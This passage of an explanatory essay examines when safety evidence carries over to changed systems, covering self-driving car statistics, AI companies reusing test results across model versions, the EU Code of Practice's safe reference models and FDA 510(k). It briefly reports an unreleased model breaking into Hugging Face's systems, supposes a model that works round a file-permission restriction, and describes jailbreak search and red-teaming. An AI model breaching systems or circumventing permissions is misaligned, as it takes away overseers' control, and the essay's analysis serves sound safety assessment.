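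Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same method to a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. They object to either counting old evidence in full or discarding it. Regulators already use several versions of the "no worse than before" idea, including "substantial equivalence" for medical devices in the United States and, for AI models, the EU's comparison with an accepted earlier model. According to the paper, the versions in transport, medical devices and industrial standards don't specify how much such a judgement should count once new evidence comes in.

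In the example, a car has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive there in spring and summer. The unit of evidence is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

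The paper's abstract mentions a "weighted amount" of earlier evidence, but the formula has no explicit weight. It counts each winter scenario in full, and the 90% judgement limits how much the winter record can support a claim about summer. In the published example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each summer scenario is worth about eight winter ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, as expected from that limit.

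The paper omits its proof, and two of its printed results look too high. For a car with 200 clean summer scenarios, it gives a confidence of 0.844 with no winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. But a prior that puts 80% on a summer failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000 can satisfy all the stated assumptions, and it gives only 0.827 with no winter evidence. The worst-case confidence cannot be higher than that. A similar check gives at most 0.847 with the winter evidence. The principle still holds, but a developer should not plan a test programme around the figure of 120.

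The paper leaves changes to the car itself, such as software updates, to future work. These changes are harder to account for because weather statistics can show that summer has fewer difficult scenarios, but no comparable statistics show how retraining changed a car's software.

### Building confidence through staged deployment

A developer can also start with a few vehicles and add more as the record of safe driving grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast the fleet can safely grow. They consider the probability of getting through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap, rather than trying to prove an extremely low accident rate.

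The assessor first states how likely it is that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. Under the least favourable prior, the probability of a mishap-free future then depends only on the ratio of future operation to past operation. Bishop and colleagues call the longest period that meets the required confidence the "confidence horizon". Some of their results are:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
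|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who gives even odds that the system is free of dangerous faults can be 95% confident that it will run safely for a further period one-fifth as long as its record so far. To be that confident about a period a hundred times as long, the assessor must have been about 95% confident before the first trip that the system had no such faults, so the record adds almost nothing.

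A growing fleet shortens the horizon in calendar time because more vehicles complete the same amount of future operation sooner. With an initial confidence of 0.92, a fixed fleet that has run for two months without a mishap can run for another ten months at 95% confidence. If vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate, a year without a mishap supports only about another year and a half. In one example, five vehicles run for two years and the manufacturer then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below 15.4 months.

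Bishop and colleagues think their model would be correct in many cases for small fleets in controlled places, such as heavy trucks in a mine. They expect it to hold in far fewer cases for cars on public roads, and their example covers only the first 100 vehicle-months of a test fleet. The model also assumes the vehicles stay the same, so a major update in the middle of the expansion brings back the problem of A and B.

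*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) goes further, listing "bootstrapping by miles" and phased deployment among schemes that won't work the way people hope, and says that testing without a driver to take over is unsafe in itself. The table partly supports this objection. The first vehicles have no operating record, so the assessment depends entirely on the assessor's initial confidence, and the people near those vehicles bear the risk if it is misplaced. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, are more open to deployment under uncertainty, which they argue may be tolerable if the expected level of safety is acceptable and the developer can rely on feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty aggressively. A developer who cut back monitoring because the early record was clean would lose that feedback.

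### Where language models break the assumptions

Even for cars, the assumption of independent trials is only approximate, since sudden bad conditions may cause several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for such clustering and found that a failure-free run sometimes justifies less confidence than a run with some failures. This may be because an unbroken run of successes could be a single lucky streak, while isolated failures suggest that outcomes don't come in streaks. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

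The assumption that trials are independent fits language model tests even less well than it fits driving miles. Many test prompts are variations on a few templates, so 3,000 prompts may amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Within a conversation, one harmful answer can also make the next more likely, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input.

The mix of uses is also less stable for a language model than for a car. A car's surroundings change with the seasons and when it moves to a new city, but a developer can measure much of that change. A language model may get new tools or a new group of users within days, and people invent uses for it that earlier records don't include.

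The largest difference from driving is that some users try to make the model fail, whereas nobody picks the weather to make a car crash. Suppose that one in a million ways of phrasing a harmful request gets past a model's refusals. A test of 2,995 random phrasings has a 99.7% chance of finding nothing, and the testers can correctly report that fewer than one phrasing in 1,000 works. But an attacker who uses a program to try a million phrasings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and share it. For anyone who has that phrasing, the failure rate may be close to 100%.

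Language model failures are also harder to count than fatal crashes, which rarely go unnoticed. A harmful answer may be missed unless somebody reads it and judges it correctly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that vague records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In its example, a log records that a car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. A log of a chatbot's errors would have the same defect if it didn't distinguish harmless requests the model refused from harmful ones it answered.

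The mathematics still works for some questions about language models. To estimate how often an AI agent accidentally deletes the wrong file, a developer can check randomly chosen sessions from different users of one fixed version. The zero-failure rule then applies reasonably well as long as the use stays similar. The argument about added monitors can also apply. If the developer leaves the weights unchanged and adds a second filter that can only block outputs, the harmful outputs that get through should be a subset of those that got through before. There is no such assurance if the developer retrains the weights.

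The ceiling also applies, since it depends only on the rules of probability. To use it, a developer needs a defensible estimate of the chance that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the developer's best evidence is the earlier comparison of nine model families, in which five successors improved, that estimate would start at about 56%. The developer would then need to be 89% confident that the new version would be safe enough even if it were worse than the old one.

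## How AI companies reuse test results between model versions

AI companies usually rely on judgement, rather than calculations like those above, to decide whether old test results still apply to a new version. OpenAI gave an unusually explicit example in December 2024, when it released o1, a model that works through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before it answers.

### Two checkpoints of o1

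Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. When they release the model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its tests. In the card for o1, OpenAI (2024) listed two checkpoints, a near-final one and the one it released on 5 December. OpenAI had made the released version better at following instructions and formatting requests. It called these changes incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and wrote, "We determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable for these improvements."

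OpenAI mostly retested the released checkpoint's behavior, including refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias. It also ran tests of the chain of thought and of other languages. It reused earlier results on the model's capabilities and did not repeat the external red teaming or the tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

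Because the base model was unchanged, OpenAI could reasonably expect o1 to know about as much as before. But a model that follows instructions better may also use its knowledge better. METR, an evaluation organisation whose findings OpenAI included in the card, estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. At that rate, if a model completed 40% of such tasks and better instruction following turned half of its spurious failures into successes, it would complete 61% without having learned anything new.

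In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi noticed that o1 often scored worse than its predecessor, o1-preview. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, explaining that the preparedness tests used an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well". Zvi objected that OpenAI had looked for dangerous capabilities in a weaker model than the one it released.

The original card did not mention the two checkpoints. OpenAI added a section about them on 19 December, two weeks after the release. The new section confirmed Zvi's main complaint, but it also showed that the refusal and jailbreak tests had used the released model, which he had doubted. OpenAI had already launched another improved version of o1 on 17 December, and it noted that the card did not cover that version.

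The missing tests matter more the closer o1 was to a rating that would have changed OpenAI's decision. The company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. It rated o1 low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small improvement was unlikely to raise a low rating by two levels, so OpenAI had better grounds for reusing its cybersecurity results than its biological ones. However, Zvi suspected that the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings were low partly because the tests had failed to draw out what the model could do.

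OpenAI reused fewer test results for its next reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, only the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and the company ran all other tests on the final model. Tests that need people are slower to repeat than automated ones, which a company can rerun whenever it changes the model.

### Releases without their own safety report

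In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, promoting the model as better at coding and following instructions. A spokesperson explained why to the trade publication CyberScoop, whose article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* quotes the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework applies to a deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's 2023 statement that it would prioritise testing models more powerful than anything else in the industry. By this reasoning, a model that could not plausibly reach a new threshold needs no new report, even if many businesses adopt it.

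Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. But he criticized OpenAI for not saying clearly that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test them.

SplxAI, a company that sells red teaming, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in a financial-advice chatbot, using a prompt it had written for GPT-4o that contained eleven security rules. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the old prompt did not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse. SplxAI got better results by writing a prompt from scratch, which took its staff four to five hours.

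This does not contradict OpenAI's reasoning, because a chatbot that strays from financial advice is nowhere near a threshold for biological weapons. But the prompt was a safeguard that businesses had written for one model, and many of them would probably have moved it to GPT-4.1 unchanged. They had reason to want a report even if OpenAI's framework did not require one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that in later tests, OpenAI and Anthropic found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 susceptible to misuse. GPT-4o is also a general chat model, so this finding does not show whether it was safer than GPT-4.1.

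OpenAI probably did not change the model's weights to make GPT-5.4 Pro. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card, and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro without one. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that Pro beat its main rivals on several benchmarks. For example, it scored 83.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. They could find no public safety tests of it. After readers responded, they added a correction saying that OpenAI's Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, and were probably the ordinary model with scaffolding that runs several attempts at a question and picks the best.

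When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the card for o3 because the two shared an underlying model. OpenAI probably reasoned, as one reader of Mahajan's post suggested, that a model safe to release even to people who build malicious scaffolding around it should also be safe with OpenAI's own scaffolding. This argument is good if the original tests included scaffolding of similar strength. Repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, a system that makes ten independent attempts and reliably recognises the correct answer would succeed about 40% of the time.

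OpenAI made an exception for GPT-5 and ran biological tests on the Pro version, because extra attempts can raise scores and the ordinary version was already near the "High" threshold. It is sensible to consider how close a model is to a threshold before reusing a result, since the same improvement matters more when the model is close. For GPT-5.4, however, outsiders could not tell how close Pro came to the next threshold.

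Mahajan and a co-author nevertheless thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed catastrophic risks, largely because OpenAI's existing filters covered it. Their stronger objection was that researchers lost information about what the best available system could do.

A former OpenAI employee proposes a more demanding standard in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. Companies would train special versions to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a biological weapon, and test those. According to the essay, only OpenAI has committed to doing this, and there is limited evidence that it follows through. Such tests would also make it easier to justify reusing results for later versions, because if even a specially trained version fails by a wide margin, a model with a modest update or new scaffolding is less likely to succeed.

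### When a change calls for a new assessment

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve companies with such policies address the timing or frequency of evaluations in them. The policies typically call for evaluation during training, before deployment and after deployment. They differ on how much a model must change before old results no longer suffice.

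Anthropic used to rely partly on numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed new tests. Its first policy, in 2023, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model assessed that way. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Because the comparison was always with the last fully assessed model, small updates would add up, and two that each doubled effective compute would together reach the threshold.

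Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this arrangement with recurring Risk Reports. The three companies' policies now all depend on a judgement about capability:

| Policy | When a changed model needs further assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | It is significantly more capable than the models in the latest Risk Report |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | It could plausibly reach a capability threshold, and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks |
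| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |

A company that relies on judgement can consider things that a compute figure misses, such as a new tool that makes an unchanged model more dangerous. But outsiders can't check a judgement as easily. Anyone with the right records could have verified a fourfold increase in compute, whereas reasonable people may disagree about whether an improvement is "significant" or "material", and the company that wants to release the model makes that decision.

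The OpenAI rule also depends on which hazards the company tracks. OpenAI rated o1's persuasive abilities in 2024, but under its 2025 framework it handles persuasion and disinformation outside these tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A successor could therefore become much more persuasive without triggering a new assessment under the framework. A rule based on capability can also miss an update that makes a model less honest or more reckless but no more capable.

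OpenAI may change these rules again soon. The Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### The argument from a safe predecessor

Many of these decisions rest on a simple argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out as an example. In the example, a new language model is an update of two earlier versions, both used safely in production for more than a year. The new model does at least as well as they did on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too.

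Lee and colleagues classify this as inductive reasoning, which generalises from what people have observed. They accept it as one way to support a safety case, but warn that it cannot guarantee future behaviour. Confidence in the conclusion depends on how well the tests represent the conditions of use and how many of those conditions they cover. For an updated model, their template adds a formal change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version, continuing measurements against limits the developer set in advance, and a record that somebody approved the revised case.

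Developers also need to say how safe the earlier version was. In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often describe a system as no worse than another without establishing how well the other was assessed. As with the Therac-20, a year without known incidents may be due to the safeguards, or nobody may have noticed the harm.

The comparison can be too easy to pass. Under the template for updates, the new version should show "no statistically significant degradation" from the earlier one. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 10 of 500 test prompts and the new one to 17. Harmful answers have risen by 70%, but the difference is not statistically significant by a standard test, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Using fewer prompts makes it easier for the developer to find no significant degradation.

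Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues recommend a better method, called non-inferiority testing. The developer states in advance the largest increase it would accept, then must show that the real increase is probably smaller. If the limit were one percentage point, the new model in this example would fail, because the results are compatible with an increase of more than three points. The developer would need to run a larger test or improve the model.

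Even a strict comparison can let safety decline gradually. If a developer compares each new version only with the one before it and accepts an increase of up to one percentage point in the rate of harmful answers, that rate could rise from 2% to 7% over five updates. Also comparing each version with a fixed reference would reveal the decline.

The o1 decision was closer to what Lee and colleagues call reasoning by analogy. In their example, a developer infers that a diagnostic tool is safe because it has the same core safety features as a tool that hospitals have used for two years and differs only in its interface. They think this can support an early assessment when there is little other evidence, but the developer has to justify the similarity, and the analogy weakens as the systems diverge. For o1, OpenAI pointed to a shared base model. Its case would have been stronger if it had rerun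 a few of the automated capability tests on the released checkpoint and shown that the scores had barely changed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for focusing on justifying a system after development, whereas in other industries a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life. This suggests that developers should decide before they start updating a model which kinds of change would invalidate which test results. Once the new model is ready and a release date is close, they have a strong incentive to conclude that the old results still apply.

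### Keeping safeguards by default

A company can also reuse a safeguard instead of a test result. Both save work, but a company that keeps a safeguard allows for the possibility that a danger is present, rather than assuming from an earlier clean result that it is still absent.

OpenAI's o1 inherited the company's earlier refusal training and its filters for the worst content. Since then, OpenAI has regularly built on earlier protections. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an overall approach to safeguards similar to that for previous models in the series, with cyber protections that build on those for GPT-5.3 Codex. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says OpenAI used its existing infrastructure to train new voice models to respond safely.

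OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records its decision to treat GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, and so to apply strong safeguards, as a precaution without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI had treated an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, as High too. After such a decision, a successor starts with the stronger safeguards and the company needs evidence to remove them, so an inconclusive test leaves them in place.

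This approach may lead people to stop checking whether the level is still high enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company first judged that its Astra model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High, and confirmed this after further tests. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. If OpenAI had carried over the old rating and its safeguards, the new model would have had too little protection.

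Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" in its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 to "low" in its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5. Both ratings are reassuring, but Anthropic would have missed the change if it had reused the first rating without a new assessment.

An inherited safeguard also needs testing on the new model, because it may not work equally well there. When OpenAI tested o1 and GPT-4o on prompts that combined text and images, 4% of o1's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. But o1 also answered 96% of the harmless requests, while GPT-4o answered only 48%. In another test, the system message, which takes priority over all other messages, told the model not to output a certain phrase. o1 did better than GPT-4o when a user tried to extract the phrase, but worse when the attempt came in a message from the developer of an app built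 on the model. OpenAI could not have predicted these mixed results from knowing that both models had refusal training.

### The case for reusing results

Full assessments are expensive and slow. Mahajan's co-author lost $6,000 when the pair accidentally ran the biology benchmark LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. A large company can afford that, but a full assessment involves many benchmarks, outside experts and studies with human participants. Roon explained the o1 card partly by saying that progress had become so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these reports.

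Testers are also scarce, so it makes sense to use them on the most capable model, where an unexpected problem would do the most damage. This is the best defence of OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1. It is weaker when less severe risks also matter, because businesses may use a cheap, less capable model far more than the flagship.

Safeguards that stay on by default have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. Safeguards can also burden users, as when GPT-4o refused half the harmless requests in the image test. If earlier results can never justify relaxing a safeguard, these drawbacks accumulate even where the safeguard prevents nothing.

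Companies can spend less on testing without assuming that old results still hold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. A company could run the automated tests on every update and repeat the slow, expensive ones only when a score moves by more than a set amount or comes near a threshold. This works if the automated tests are sensitive to the changes that matter. If every version already scores close to 100% on a test, that test cannot show an improvement, so an unchanged score is no reason to keep an old result.

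OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage, from research through internal use to public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A model that passes in a sandbox with no internet access must therefore pass again before employees use it for practical work, even if its weights have not changed. OpenAI acknowledges that this slows releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

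## EU and US rules that let a changed product rely on an earlier one

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when old test results still apply, but some regulators have written rules for that decision. In the European Union, a developer can skip some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an accepted earlier one. In the United States, makers of medical devices have used a similar comparison since 1976, so researchers have had time to count some of the failures that followed.

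### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models make possible. The Code of Practice gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page for the Code lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In September 2026 that page still had the July 2025 version and mentioned no revision.

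The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires that, before a company puts a model on the market, it identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

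Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model may qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

### Which earlier models can serve as a reference

An earlier model can be the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

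- It was on the market before the chapter appeared. Otherwise, it must have completed the full assessment with acceptable results, and the EU's AI Office must have received the company's report on it.
- The company knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

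The allowance for older models covers some powerful ones. The Future of Life Institute's unofficial web copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the chairs who led the drafting, which names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models already on the EU market. Their developers can use these models as references, although none had been assessed under the Code when the Code was published.

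Without this rule, no model could have been a reference on the day the Code appeared, and a company would have had to do a full assessment even for a model weaker than one already in public use. But a company may have no grounds to doubt an old model simply because nobody has looked for them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the Act. An old model could therefore serve as a reference for two years before its own assessment is due.

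A new developer can't simply rely on o3 as the earlier model. Samwald and colleagues presume that a company knows enough about its own models, and about any other model if it has the weights and all the other information a full assessment would need. It would have neither for a rival's closed model such as o3. It might be able to rely on a model with downloadable weights if that model's developer had also shared enough about how it was built and tested.

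A model that qualified by comparison probably can't become the reference for the next one. A reference must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the chapter, and such a model has skipped parts of that assessment. This restriction isn't explicit in the chapter, but it would prevent the gradual decline that can happen when a developer compares each version only with the one before.

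### When a new model is similarly safe or safer

The new model must also meet three conditions for each risk:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for this harm to come about.
- On relevant, up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
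- The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee materially raising the risk, and it has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The comparison is between single model versions, so a company can't combine the benchmark scores of one version with the safeguards of another, even if it sells both under the same name.

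The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. The chapter doesn't specify the size of this margin. Suppose the reference model answers 60% of 200 biology questions correctly and the new model answers 58%. If the questions are independent random samples, the new model's true score could still be about six percentage points higher than the reference model's, at 95% confidence. With 2,000 questions, it could be only about half a point higher. A company that uses a short benchmark should therefore want the new model to score well below the reference model.

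The company must compare safeguards as well as capabilities, so removing a safeguard can defeat its claim to rely on the earlier model. Suppose a company releases the same weights again without the filter that blocked questions about biological weapons. The benchmark scores don't change, but the company knows of a difference that could easily raise the risk. It would have to show that the filter had been preventing almost nothing, or that another safeguard does the same job. Under this rule, a company would therefore struggle to justify removing safeguards by citing an earlier model's good record.

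### What a company may skip

The status changes these duties:

| Ordinary duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | Not required for that risk |
| After release, give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
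| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk the company identified |
| Publish a summary of the model's safety report, where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the company's general safety framework, where this is needed for the same purpose | Not required if all the company's models qualify |

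The chapter is less clear about a model that qualifies for some risks but not others. It says a model must qualify for every identified risk to be exempt from six-monthly updates, but it doesn't state this condition for the exemption from publishing a summary of the model's report, so a company might claim that exemption too easily. Since a company judges similarity one risk at a time, the sensible reading is that it should still publish what people need to know about the risks for which the model doesn't qualify.

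The company must still do most of its other work. It must identify and estimate the risks, run its own rigorous evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, maintain adequate safeguards and security, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model justifying the choice of reference and the claim of similarity. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the claim before release, but it can examine the reasons afterwards.

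The chapter also allows a company to reuse parts of a model's own previous assessment that are "still appropriate", whether or not the model qualifies as similarly safe. For example, a company could keep an analysis of how attackers might obtain a pathogen and repeat only the tests of how much the model would help them.

The exemptions mostly remove outside scrutiny. The company still has to do its own testing, so it saves less work than one might expect, and it loses the outside reviewers who are most likely to notice what its own testers missed.

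### A smaller sibling and a more capable successor

Suppose a company has fully assessed its largest model and now wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version trained on similar data. The small model scores well below the large one on general knowledge, biology and hacking. It has the same filters, and the company has tested them on the small model. The company can probably rely on the earlier assessment for biological weapons risk, because an attacker who needs expert advice would get less of it from the small model than from the large one, which is already available.

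Cyberattacks are harder to judge, because a lower price may let attackers try more often. Suppose the large model breaks into a certain kind of system in 30% of attempts and costs $10 per attempt, while the small one succeeds in 8% and costs $1. For $10, an attacker could make one attempt with the large model, or ten with the small one and have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The small model would still rank as safer on a benchmark that allows one attempt per task.

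Samwald and colleagues list several possible sources of risk, including computing power, the ability to run many copies at once, the number of users and the way a company distributes a model, so a company shouldn't ignore the effect of price. If the company also let people download the small model's weights, they could run the model without the filters, and the comparison with a large model available only through the company's own service would probably fail.

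A more capable successor would usually fail the benchmark condition. For example, a large gain in finding security flaws can't count as minor when the risk is cyberattack. Even if a much stronger filter made the successor less dangerous overall, its scores would still be higher than the reference model's, so it would need the full assessment and outside evaluators. This strictness is reasonable because outsiders should try to get past a stronger filter.

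A successor might improve greatly at programming but not at biology. The chapter requires "relevant" benchmarks, which might mean only biological ones when the risk is biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's web copy is worded differently and calls for benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. Under that wording, the successor probably could not rely on the earlier model for biology either, because its general scores have risen. The stricter version makes more sense for large gains, because a model that is better at planning and using software may help somebody more in a laboratory even if it knows no more biology.

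Had the rule existed when OpenAI released o1, relying on it would have required at least light benchmarks on the released checkpoint.

### Why the drafters allowed comparisons

Samwald and colleagues base the chapter partly on proportionality, the principle that scrutiny should match the risk. Companies therefore "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) had explained that a measure should be suitable and necessary for its purpose and shouldn't impose an excessive burden. That draft referred to "safe originator models", apparently the forerunner of safe reference models. Hugging Face, commenting on the draft in *EU AI Act*, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work on models derived from others.

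The final rule doesn't require the new model to be derived from the "originator", although the word suggests that it is. A company may therefore compare two models that it trained separately, but similar scores would then be weaker evidence that the models behave alike in other ways.

Relying on light benchmark scores is also in some tension with another of the drafters' principles. Oliver and colleagues wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, which are indirect measures of what people really want to know, because companies can satisfy them without being safe. Light benchmark scores are useful proxies for risks that depend mainly on what a model can do, since a model that knows less biology and plans less well will usually be less help in making a weapon. They are less useful for loss of control, which also depends on what a model tends to do.

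For example, a company might train its model to persist longer when a task goes wrong. The new version scores no higher on short questions about computing, but when it lacks permission to open a file, it looks for a way round the restriction instead of stopping. The benchmark condition might not catch this, because requiring the new version's score to be no higher than the reference model's makes sense only for tests where a higher score means more danger.

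The condition on differences covers propensities, but only differences the company knows about. A careful company would find many changes through its required internal evaluations, which must cover propensities as well as capabilities. But the company also decides which tests are relevant and whether a difference is material, and it may do so without outside evaluators for that risk. The simplest remedy would be to run the same behavioural tests on both versions, in realistic settings with tools, before making the claim.

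### If the reference turns out to be unsafe

A reference model can lose its status, for instance after an attack shows that its risks were not acceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or treat the newer model as subject to every duty in the chapter, in which case it must complete all the work it had skipped.

Six months is a long time if the newer model has the same flaw and is in wide use, but other duties apply sooner. The chapter gives a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a model's report, and its definition of a similar model includes a safe reference model. A serious incident or near miss involving the older model should therefore prompt the company to reconsider the newer one within a "reasonable amount of time". The company must also address any risk it no longer considers acceptable, and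 may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

It's too early to know whether companies using the EU rule will release more dangerous models. Medical devices provide a longer record. In 1976 the US Congress gave the FDA broad authority over devices and let manufacturers bring many of them to market by comparing them with earlier ones. Manufacturers notify the FDA under section 510(k) of the federal food and drug law, naming an earlier device called a predicate. If the FDA finds the new device "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, it clears the new device for sale.

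To be substantially equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This often takes laboratory tests, but most clearances don't require a clinical trial. The FDA reserves premarket approval, a more demanding process, mainly for the highest-risk devices.

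Like the EU Code, the US rules gave special treatment to products already on sale. A device sold before 28 May 1976 could be a predicate even if nobody had systematically assessed its safety. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) concluded that the 510(k) process generally could not establish that a device was safe and effective, because it compared devices with predicates that had often never been assessed for either. The report recommended replacing the process. It did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe, and it accepted that their long use in medicine gave some confidence in them.

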